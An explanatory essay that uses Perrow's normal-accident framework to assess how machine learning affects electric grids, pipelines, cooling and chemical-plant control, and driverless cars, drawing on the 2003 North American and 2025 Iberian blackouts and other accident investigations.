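Electric grids relied on automatic control long before anyone proposed adding machine learning. Perrow put them among the tightly coupled systems on his chart, though on the linear side. Machine learning can do little to tighten a grid's coupling in the seconds after a fault, because automatic devices already act faster than people can. It could still move a grid on the chart by making its behaviour harder to understand, or by leading companies to run it with smaller reserves. The best evidence on how grids fail comes from two blackouts that AI did not cause, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

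### Why a grid has so little slack

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two physical properties that make a grid tightly coupled. First, electricity travels at close to the speed of light and couldn't be stored cheaply in large quantities, so power stations had to generate it at the moment people used it. Large batteries have eased that limit since 2004, but most can supply power for only a few hours. Second, operators can't choose which line alternating current takes. It divides among all the available paths, with more flowing through those that resist it least. If a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

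Supply and demand on an electric grid have to match from second to second, and the frequency of the current shows whether they do. It is normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when people use more power than generators supply, and rises when they use less. A large deviation can damage turbines, so if the frequency drops too far, automatic devices cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding.

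Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that flows in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying it raises voltage, and absorbing it lowers voltage. Reactive power does not travel far along busy lines, so each region has to balance its own. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when they carry less power. This effect was central to the Spanish blackout.

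Relays, the devices that detect short circuits, can disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second. Human operators act more slowly, and they must run the grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without further failures, a rule called the N-1 criterion. After such a loss, the North American rules of 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to rearrange the system so that it could survive another. The spare capacity this requires is a planned buffer that gives operators time to deal with a single failure, but if several parts fail, they may have only seconds to respond.

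### North America, August 14, 2003

One August afternoon, an area of the United States and Ontario with about 50 million people lost power. At 3:05 p.m. the grid could still have kept running after any one of more than 800 possible failures. Most of the problems by then were in the computers that people used to monitor it.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost its alarms shortly after 2:14 p.m., when the alarm software stalled while processing an event. Nothing alerted the operators, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. At 2:41 the server running the software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

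MISO, which oversaw reliability across the region, had also lost an important tool, a program that estimated the state of the grid from measurements every five minutes. The program gave a bad result at 12:15, and an analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. After someone noticed, the program failed again because a line in southern Ohio had hit a tree at 2:02 and the program's data still showed the line as working. Losing that line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's area and mattered only because it stopped MISO from seeing how precarious FirstEnergy's system was becoming.

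Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines hit trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring company had already phoned about one line that had disconnected and reconnected, but a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because it conflicted with the control room's information.

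At 4:05:57 a fourth line, Sammis-Star, disconnected although nothing had touched it. Its relay measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would during a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line as designed. As the overload spread, more relays disconnected lines that had no short circuit. By 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The investigators concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started.

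The grid had about an hour of slack that nobody used. FirstEnergy could have cut off some customers to relieve the remaining lines, but its operators didn't know they needed to. The investigators judged the blackout preventable and cited violations of reliability rules and poor tree-trimming. The blackout therefore doesn't meet Perrow's strict test for a normal accident.

*What's wrong with the electric grid?* (Lerner, 2014), a magazine account of the 2003 blackout, reports that experts widely agree such failures are nearly unavoidable. Lerner also recalls that John Casazza, a former utility executive, warned in 1998 that plans to deregulate electricity would increase the risk of blackouts. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the 2003 blackout, but that doesn't show that a well-maintained grid would never have one.

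### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal began with too much voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, calls it the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe in more than 20 years.

At 12:03 p.m. the voltage and power flow in Spain began to oscillate about once every second and a half. The oscillation lasted nearly five minutes and returned at 12:16. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) suggests that the source was probably a faulty control in a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in who is blamed. At 12:19 a slower oscillation, of a kind that often affects the whole European grid, grew unusually strong.

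Following an agreed plan, Spanish and French operators switched on more lines, reduced Spain's exports, and set a direct-current cable between the two countries to carry a constant amount of power. This calmed the oscillations, but the lines carried less power, so the voltage rose. The oscillations had earlier pulled the voltage down, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Red Eléctrica had asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

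Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, which raised the voltage again. Small generators such as rooftop panels were also disconnecting, and Red Eléctrica could not directly observe those below one megawatt.

The cascade began at 12:32:57, when a transformer in the Granada region disconnected plants generating 355 megawatts. Generators that disconnect no longer absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose and more of them disconnected. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more a second later. By 12:33:24 the Spanish system had collapsed, 27 seconds after the first loss.

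Load shedding started automatically as the frequency fell. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, but cutting off customers also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage further. According to Red Eléctrica, this spread the voltage problem to the north of the country, though the collapse was already under way. The cable to France also made matters worse. Operators had set it to constant power half an hour earlier, so it kept exporting 1,000 megawatts while Spain was running short.

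Red Eléctrica lists 18 successive circumstances in the blackout, many of them failures by other companies. It blames conventional power plants for absorbing too little reactive power, and several plants for disconnecting at voltages they should have tolerated. ENTSO-E also found that some generators had not followed the requirements, but that the requirements themselves were weak. They did not specify how conventional plants should respond to rapid changes, and plants faced no penalty for missing their targets. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, which left little margin before generators disconnected. The investigating panel found no single root cause. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies, so some of the early sequence may stay uncertain.

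This blackout comes closer to a system accident than the one in 2003, since the operators' response to one problem helped cause another. But it doesn't fully qualify under Perrow's strict test either, because better settings at some generators might have stopped the cascade.

### Do grids still belong on the linear side?

Perrow's distinction between linear and complex interactions divides the steps of the two blackouts roughly as follows.

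| Blackout | Step | Unanticipated interaction? |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Three lines hit overgrown trees | No, the cause was poor maintenance |
| 2003 | The stalled alarm program disabled the backup server as well | Yes |
| 2003 | The loss of a distant line stopped MISO's monitoring program | Yes |
| 2003 | Relays treated an overload as a short circuit | Partly, since they worked as designed |
| 2025 | Calming the oscillations raised the voltage | Partly, since engineers understood the effect but not where it would lead |
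| 2025 | Load shedding raised the voltage further | Yes |

Several of these steps match Perrow's signs of complexity. The silent alarms gave operators indirect and misleading information. The backup server offered no protection because the faulty program moved to it too, which made the fault a common-mode failure. In Spain, the controls for oscillation and voltage affected each other, and disconnecting generators created a feedback loop.

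*Cascading Failures* (Talukdar, 2003) explains why such sequences are hard to predict. Gradual changes alternate with sudden ones as switches open, and the outcome depends on the grid's condition when the trouble starts, which can vary in a great many ways. Small changes can have disproportionate effects, and nobody knows exactly when every protective device will act. Even with recordings, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought it might never be possible to prove completely what happened in the fastest stage of the 2003 blackout.

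There is a reasonable case for Perrow's original placement. On most days, losing a generator has roughly the effect planners calculated. Engineers understood the individual mechanisms behind both blackouts, and ENTSO-E considers the remedies for the Spanish one feasible with existing technology. But in both cases people could not follow the combination of failures as it happened, which is a mark of complexity.

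A grid probably belongs near the middle of the horizontal axis. Its interactions are mostly linear as long as it can survive the next failure, but they become complex when several failures have used up its reserves. It may also be moving toward the complex end as more companies and small generators connect to it. According to the American Public Power Association, a white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, notes that the power system is recognized as becoming more complex. Engineers don't always use the word in Perrow's sense, but rooftop panels that operators can't see do add complexity in his sense.

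### Forecasts and advice

Grid operators mostly describe AI as a way to predict events or advise people. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, discusses more accurate forecasts and software that recommends actions to operators. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, has experimented with several uses of AI. Its *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential but that companies will not realise it overnight.

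Other organisations describe similar roles. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in 2022, partly because control-room staff faced too much data and growing mental strain. NREL, a US government laboratory, has proposed a language model for grid work called eGridGPT. Another US government laboratory, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), wrote that machine learning could in future become a "trusted partner" for grid operators.

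A forecast changes a grid's position on Perrow's chart very little as long as the grid has reserves to absorb errors. Demand forecasts were too low in the days leading up to August 14, 2003, but the grid was still secure at 3:05 that afternoon. An error becomes more dangerous if many companies rely on the same forecasting model, because they could all have too little generation ready at the same time.

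Good forecasts could also tighten coupling if companies use them to justify smaller reserves. FirstEnergy's emergency ratings, which set how much power a line could carry, assumed for many lines a cooling wind of about 1.9 metres per second. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was below 0.6 metres per second, so lines there had less room for extra power than the ratings implied. The first three failures were caused by trees, not by the low wind. A learning system that predicted the wind accurately could make the ratings safer, but the gain would disappear if the company used every improvement to push more power through the lines.

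Advice from software can help operators more in the half-hour before a cascade than during it. In Ohio, a program that compared FirstEnergy's screens with its neighbour's phone calls might have prompted someone to ask why the alarms were silent. In Spain, software might have calculated how much each step to calm the oscillations would raise the voltage, early enough for staff to reconnect more shunt reactors. In Perrow's terms, such advice would help people use the slack they already have.

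Machine-learning advice could also make operators worse at responding to problems. FirstEnergy's operators trusted a system that had stopped working without any sign of failure, and they discounted people who gave them correct information. Operators who get good advice from a model every day for years may react the same way when it is wrong. A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person has enough time and independent information to disagree.

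### Replacing a fixed rule with a learned one

Grids already routinely use closed-loop control, in which software acts on equipment without a person approving each action. Relays disconnect lines, generators adjust their output, and load shedding begins at a set frequency. Machine learning would change the rule these devices follow. An engineer can read a rule that disconnects customers when the frequency falls to 49 cycles per second, but may be able to study a neural network that makes the same decision only by testing how it responds.

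The most ambitious proposals use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. It has to learn mainly in a simulator, because its mistakes on a real grid could cause blackouts. PNNL's HADREC project (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control) is one example. A controller of this type would decide, for example, which customers to disconnect as voltage collapsed. Asking a person to approve each step would defeat its purpose, because the decision has to take effect within seconds.

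If designers had trained such a controller only on simulated power shortages, it would probably have learned that disconnecting customers helps, and it might have repeated the fixed rule's mistake in the Spanish blackout. A controller also trained on simulated overvoltages might have done better than the existing scheme, which responded to frequency and ignored the rising voltage. But a simulator covers only the interactions its builders know about, and no blackout in continental Europe had ever involved this kind of cascade, so designers would have had to anticipate it.

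Learned relays would raise a different problem. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by a committee of engineers, lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. These faults, such as a broken wire lying on dry ground, can start fires or kill people, but they draw so little current that ordinary relays can miss them. Better detection would be valuable, but if a company installed the same model in thousands of relays, all of them could misread the same unusual condition at once. Ordinary relays did this in 2003, but engineers could at least work out why from a few measurements of current and voltage.

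Fixed limits around a learned controller would reduce these risks. A simple device could stop the controller from disconnecting more than a set amount of demand, or any demand when the voltage is already high. Learned controllers have run cooling equipment in individual buildings under similar limits, but a mistake on a grid can spread beyond one site and reach neighbouring countries.

### Data centres that disconnect together

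AI also affects grids through the electricity its data centres use. In July 2024 a damaged line in northern Virginia disconnected and reconnected several times, causing a brief dip in voltage each time. Protective equipment at nearby data centres switched them to backup power after counting several dips within a minute. This removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid, as much as a large power station produces. NERC's review found that frequency and voltage rose but the grid remained stable.

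Each data centre protected its own computers, much as trading firms protected themselves by withdrawing from the market during the Flash Crash. The danger arose because many data centres in the same area used similar settings. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of the largest generator, but they had less reason to expect so many customers to disconnect at once. In Perrow's terms, these similar settings were a common-mode connection that did not appear on any diagram of the grid.

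The Spanish blackout shows why a sudden loss of demand can matter, since it raises the voltage and high voltage can disconnect generators. A short circuit could therefore cause a group of data centres to disconnect, which would raise the voltage and disconnect power stations as well. Each of these steps has occurred, though in different places. Grid companies could prevent the sequence by requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips, or to reconnect gradually.

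Large training runs create another interaction. Thousands of processors may pause and resume together, so a data centre's demand can swing by many megawatts within seconds. This is a new source of disturbance for equipment that engineers designed around slower changes. These effects come from the amount and pattern of power use, not from what the AI models do or how well they work.

### Pipelines

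Pipelines do not appear on Perrow's chart, and they have more slack than electric grids. Gas moves along a large pipeline at perhaps 50 kilometres an hour at most, and the pipe stores compressed gas, known as line pack. If a supplier stops pumping, customers can draw on this gas for some time while operators find another source. Liquids compress very little, so an oil pipeline has a much smaller buffer, and closing a valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure wave through it.

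The main interactions in a single pipeline are also fairly linear. Gas enters at one end, compressors push it along, and customers take it out. The slack disappears if the pipe bursts, because the escaping gas may ignite before anyone can close a valve. A burst can be violent, but it is usually a component failure, caused by something like corrosion or a bad weld.

Leak detection is an obvious use for machine learning. The usual software compares what enters a pipeline with what leaves it and raises an alarm if the difference is too large, but normal operations, such as starting a pump, can look like a leak. In July 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, while staff were shutting it down. The control room received alarms, but staff thought a bubble of vapour in the pipe had caused them. They restarted the pipeline twice, pumping more oil out of the break. According to the National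 Transportation Safety Board's investigation, 17 hours passed before the company realised the pipeline had burst.

A learned detector would not have made the system more tightly coupled, because control room staff had hours to act. It might have distinguished a leak from a bubble more reliably, but staff explained away the alarms they already had, so the benefit would have depended on how they responded to better ones. US rules require pipeline companies to define controllers' responsibilities in an emergency and to have a plan for managing alarms. A company that adopts a learned detector could use that plan to specify when staff must stop pumping, even if they doubt the alarm.

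Automatic pressure control leaves much less room for judgement. In September 2018 a crew in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, was replacing an old gas main. The devices that controlled the pressure in the local network still measured it in the old pipe. When the crew disconnected that pipe, the readings fell, and the devices let in more gas to compensate. High-pressure gas reached homes whose appliances could not withstand it. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

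The Merrimack Valley accident did not require any device to malfunction. A learned controller with the same reading would probably have opened the valves too. One with readings from several parts of the network might have detected that they conflicted, but a simple independent limit on the pressure might also have caught the problem. The NTSB blamed the company's weak management of the engineering work, whose plans did not account for the sensors. The accident still shows that a local gas network can be tightly coupled, although people usually have time to act when something goes wrong on a long-distance pipeline.

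Gas and electricity also depend on each other. Many power stations burn gas that arrives by pipeline, and some of the equipment that produces and pumps the gas runs on electricity. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, wells and power stations froze, and the grid's operator ordered power cuts to prevent a complete collapse. Some of the cuts stopped gas facilities, which left power stations with even less fuel. The gas already held in a pipeline, called line pack, can delay this feedback, but it runs down during a long shortage. A learned controller for either network would need information about both, because cutting power to a customer to protect the grid could shut down the compressor that supplies a power station.

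### Loss of heat, water and hospital power

Unlike most of the disasters Perrow considered, a blackout harms people mainly by stopping services they depend on. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists health care, water supply, heating, transport and communications among the services that need electricity. Driverless taxis have since stalled in the street during a power cut, too. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel and may fail. People who use medical equipment at home often have only a battery.

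The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on the weather and on how long the power is off. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm of February 2021, about two-thirds of them from hypothermia. Not all of these people died because of the power cuts, and they died over several days, not all at once, so the storm does not clearly meet Perrow's standard. Still, the victims were mostly ordinary residents with no control over the grid, and a complete collapse could have lasted much longer. It is reasonable to say that a long blackout in extreme weather has catastrophic potential and that a blackout of a few hours on a mild day does not.

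A machine-learning system in closed-loop control of a grid needs stricter limits than one that only advises operators. If an advisory system makes a bad forecast, the operators and reserves are still in place, so its mistakes should usually be recoverable. A controller that can disconnect generators across a region could cause a blackout before anyone understood its decision, so it needs strict limits on how much it can disconnect. Companies also need to be able to restart the grid without the controller. In April 2025, Spain began its recovery with power from France and Morocco, while Portugal had to start with two power stations that could run without outside electricity. Staff will need to practise restarting the grid by hand, because the computers that run a learned controller may also lose power.

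## Cooling and chemical plants: what happens when a learned controller runs the equipment?

Machine learning already controls some equipment directly. Google described such a controller for data-centre cooling in 2018, and another began running part of a Japanese chemical plant in 2022. Both learned to save energy, and engineers kept the older controls as a fallback in both cases. The plants differ much more than the controllers do. A cooling system usually has plenty of slack, whereas Perrow put chemical plants next to nuclear plants in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant. Comparing the two cases helps show whether a learned controller changes a plant's position on the chart or takes on the position the plant already had.

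### From advice to control at Google

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind began using a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that staff learned some useful practices from the program, such as spreading the work across more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Google then let the program apply the settings directly.

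Every five minutes, the program collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The program discards actions whose effects are too uncertain, then chooses the most efficient remaining action that satisfies a list of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against a separate list before carrying it out. If the program breaks a limit, the equipment moves smoothly to a neutral state. Staff can also switch the program off at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

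When direct control began, cooling took about 12 percent less energy than before. Nine months later the saving was about 30 percent. Google kept the program within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, but planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's program as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control. The program's place on Perrow's chart depends on what it can do to the equipment and how easily people can correct it, so the label makes little difference.

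### Trials in two commercial buildings

Demand for cooling is fairly steady in a Google data centre, but in most buildings it changes with the number of people inside. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar program at two such sites, a plant that cooled several university buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the program and the usual rule-based controller ran the equipment on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9 percent at the university and 13 percent at the commercial building, with no loss of comfort.

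The savings were larger when the weather was cool and demand was low. Luo and colleagues suggest that on hot, busy days the equipment ran near its maximum, so the plant had less slack and the program had fewer options.

Safety limits were hard to write because a building manager could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but could not list every one beforehand. The final list had 59 limits on the program's actions and 24 on their results, such as water temperatures. The program was guaranteed to obey the limits on its actions, but it could only predict whether the results would stay within limits, and the managers tolerated small violations there. Some limits also conflicted, so at times no action satisfied them all. These conflicts among the safety rules are a minor example of the unplanned interactions Perrow described.

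### How much slack a cooling system has

A cooling fault takes time to do damage. Cold water in the pipes and the building itself keep absorbing heat after the chillers stop, an effect called thermal inertia. Large sites also have several chillers, pumps and cooling towers, so when one unit fails, another can often take over. As a last resort, staff can switch off the servers, which then stop producing heat almost at once, and move their work to another data centre. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the crew at Three Mile Island still needed cooling water.

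These reserves can fail together. During a heatwave in July 2022, several redundant cooling systems stopped working at a Google data centre in London. Staff switched off part of the site to protect the machines, and customers lost service. Rooms packed with AI processors can also overheat within minutes, and suddenly switching off a very large site may disturb the electric grid. But the chain of effects is usually easy to follow, since heat passes from the servers to the water and then to the air outside. Data-centre cooling therefore belongs on the linear side of the chart, with looser coupling than a chemical plant.

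### A distillation column in Japan

Chemical plants are complex in Perrow's sense partly because engineers save fuel by using waste heat from one process step to heat another. A disturbance in the first step then spreads to the second, and if material from the second returns to the first, the disturbance can return with it. The coupling is also tight, because people often cannot pause a reaction while they investigate.

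The first chemical plant to adopt reinforcement learning for direct control used it on this kind of connection. At Yokkaichi in Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat and steam supply the energy, and rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset the process. Conventional automatic control could not manage the column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

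Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reports that it and the plant's owner, JSR, let a learned controller run those valves (Yokogawa 2022). The controller first trained on a simulator built from the plant's design. Engineers checked its decisions against past data, including records of problems, and then against live data. Operators entered its suggested settings by hand before it controlled the valves directly. It then ran them for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The existing safety systems, including interlocks and emergency shutdown devices, stayed in place, and staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

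The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems in that time, although outside temperatures had varied by about 40°C. The column used 40 percent less steam than it had under manual control. Yokogawa also reported that the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. However, a later Yokogawa article, *"A world's first" is now routine*, mentions that a new, more stable version went into service after that shutdown, so the year of operation did not test one unchanged model.

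In the same article, a member of the plant's staff says the controller is 100 percent reliable, but one good year cannot show that. The evidence also comes from companies that sell or use the controller. It is good evidence that the controller can do the job and save energy, but weak evidence about rare accidents.

### Wider use in 2025 and 2026

Later projects have given learned controllers more to do. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas usually contains hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. The agents took over in three phases, and the plant's existing safety functions stayed in place. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, and about 5 percent less electricity.

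*Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) describes a product for the plastics maker Borouge International. Running a control room could involve far more connections than adjusting two valves, depending on which decisions people keep.

Yokogawa also made AI control a standard feature of CENTUM, its main control system for industrial plants, and began selling the feature on November 19 (Yokogawa, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI runs inside the same controller that handles a plant's ordinary control loops, and Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. A fault in the shared software could affect many customers, but their plants are mostly separate, so the failures would not necessarily combine into one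 large accident.

### Does the controller move the plant on the chart?

The controllers for data-centre cooling and the Yokkaichi column have similar roles, but the consequences of a mistake are very different.

| | Data-centre cooling | Butadiene column |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller sets | Cooling equipment across the site | Two valves |
| First fallback | Ordinary cooling rules | Conventional control, with operators adjusting the valves |
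| Last resort | Switch off the servers | Emergency shutdown of the process |
| Serious damage if that fails | Lost service and ruined machines | Fire or explosion |

At Yokkaichi, the controller's position on Perrow's chart comes mostly from the plant. Butadiene is flammable and the column depends on waste heat whether a person or the AI operates the two valves.

Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder to understand and so increases normal accidents. The 35-day test at Yokkaichi offers some support for this. Several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they "had not thought of". An operator who cannot tell a clever adjustment from a malfunction has less useful information than before. But the staff later became comfortable with the controller and learned from its methods. It could also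 adjust both valves at once, which a person could not, so it may have prevented some of the small disturbances that lead to larger ones.

The controller's effect on coupling depends on whether the company keeps the steam capacity it no longer uses. Steam gives the column a source of heat independent of the neighbouring process, so the spare capacity serves as a reserve. If the company removes it, the column will rely more on waste heat and have less slack when that supply is disturbed.

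Manual skill is another reserve, because conventional automation could not run these valves alone and the fallback still needs people who know how to adjust them. JSR's production manager gave the loss of experienced staff as one reason for trying new technology. If their replacements rarely control the column by hand, they may be less able to take over when the AI fails.

The case for a change of position on Perrow's chart is stronger at Fadhili, where several agents control connected parts of one process. Perrow lists multiple interacting controls as a sign of complexity. Training the agents to work together may reduce conflicts between them, but it makes their joint behaviour harder for a person to check one control at a time. A learned controller's position on the chart therefore depends mostly on the plant it runs, and it changes the plant's position only if it adds connections, hides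 information or leads the company to give up reserves.

### Bursting

Adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting their model of a plant, can fail in a way that fixed ones do not. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting, which engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s. The controller works well for a long time, suddenly makes the plant oscillate, and then becomes stable again.

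The cause is a shortage of information. Suppose a controller keeps a tank 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings. It assumes that the next temperature will be *a* times the present one plus *b* times the heater setting, and estimates *a* and *b* from experience. While the heater stays at 5, every measurement gives the same equation:

10 = 10*a* + 5*b*

The true values might be *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, but *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 fit just as well. Small measurement errors can push the estimates from the first pair towards the second, and nobody will notice because the temperature stays at 10.

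Then something warms the tank to 11 degrees. The wrong estimates make the heater seem five times weaker than it is, so the controller cuts the setting from 5 to 0.5 to bring the temperature back to 10. The temperature falls to 6 instead. If the estimates have not yet changed, the controller raises the setting to 23, and the temperature jumps to 26. These swings provide enough varied data to correct the estimates, and the tank settles down until another long quiet period makes the estimates wrong again.

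Bursting is a good example of complexity in Perrow's sense, because it comes from the controller and the plant acting on each other, and an operator who has never seen it would probably be baffled. A long stable record is little reassurance, because stability allows the estimates to drift. A few swings might only waste energy in a cooling system with plenty of slack, but in a chemical plant with heat recovery they could spread to the next process step.

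Luo and colleagues had a related problem, although they did not report bursting. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so models trained on its records often ignored those settings and predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions. The predictions looked accurate, but the program had to predict the effect of changing the settings. The engineers found the fault by checking how the model responded to small changes. They also preferred to train on data from periods when the program was in control, since it had taken a wider range of actions.

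Trying unfamiliar settings gives a controller information it lacks, but it also disturbs the plant. A building can tolerate the disturbance better than a column full of flammable liquid can. A model that stays fixed between updates cannot undergo the drift that causes bursting, but it can become outdated as equipment wears or engineers change the plant.

### What an independent shutdown system changes

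An independent safety shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so it can work even when the ordinary controller is wrong. It monitors a few quantities, such as pressure, and stops the process if one passes a fixed limit. It does not need to predict what the AI will do or determine why the pressure is rising.

This differs from Google's two lists of limits, which check an action before it takes effect. Luo and colleagues' program could guarantee its actions but not all their effects, so an action could pass both checks and still have an unexpected result. A system that responds to the actual state of the plant can protect against such results when checking actions cannot.

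The March 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery shows why that protection matters. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. The level indicator showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, killing 15 people. The tower had no automatic device to stop the inflow when the liquid got too high. A learned controller relying on the same indicator could have made the same mistake, but a cut-off with its own working sensor would probably have prevented the disaster.

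A chemical plant with such a cut-off is still tightly coupled. The cut-off guards against the accidents its designers anticipated, but a dangerous combination of conditions might not cross any of its limits. Stopping one step can also disturb another that depends on its heat. If the AI saves energy by operating closer to the limits, it may cause more shutdowns and therefore more restarts, which can be dangerous, as Texas City showed.

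A shutdown system can also become less independent of the AI as companies add software. The 2026 version of CENTUM can estimate a chemical's concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. This estimate is useful for routine control, but in Perrow's terms it is indirect information. If the shutdown system relied on the same estimate as the AI, one bad sensor could cause both to act on a wrong value.

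The case for separate protection is strongest where an accident could reach the public. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England killed 28 people and damaged part of the nearby town. *Accidents, Normal* notes that it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and many residents were out shopping. Before a company extends AI from two valves to a whole process, it should review its shutdown limits, because engineers may have chosen them for the way people used to run the plant.

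## Driverless cars: one vehicle or the whole fleet?

Driverless cars, like chemical plant shutdown systems, rely on the idea that stopping is usually safer than continuing. When the software can't determine what to do, the car generally stops and alerts a person who can help. This works well for one car on a quiet street, but if hundreds of cars stop at once, they can block ambulances and fire engines. A single car and a fleet therefore belong in different places on Perrow's chart.

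Most of the evidence about fleets comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs robotaxis (driverless taxis) in 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo appears often in the records below partly because it has many cars on the road, so the records don't show that its cars are worse than its competitors'.

### One car: the death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 39 miles an hour, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Macrae (2022) analysed the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, using 48 official, company and press reports.

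| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg, then kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds before | It classified her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and slightly adjusted the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds before | It classified her as a bicycle and registered an emergency, which started a one-second delay to rule out a false alarm |
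| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ended and an alarm sounded for the employee |
| 0.7 seconds after | The employee braked |

Each time the classification changed, the software could no longer use Herzberg's earlier movements to predict where she was going. It also could not assign a destination to a pedestrian outside a marked crossing, so it depended on the movement history it kept losing. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard once a crash was imminent, because it expected the employee to do that. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

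The employee was therefore the only remaining safeguard. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive and, according to records, her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had no automatic check on whether the remaining employee was paying attention, no formal safety plan, and no procedure that let worried staff halt testing.

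The crash has some features of a system accident. The classification, the path prediction and the delay interacted badly, and there were less than six seconds to respond. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only 2.1 feet further to clear the car. But Uber had clearly not tried very hard to be safe, so the crash does not meet Perrow's later test for a system accident. Macrae groups the causes as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural, and better management could have dealt with many of them.

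A moving car is tightly coupled to the road for a few seconds at a time. After a crash, other drivers can usually brake or go round, so the failure rarely spreads beyond a few vehicles. Perrow put ordinary road traffic among the systems to tolerate and improve, and a single driverless car gives little reason to change that classification.

### Crashes per mile

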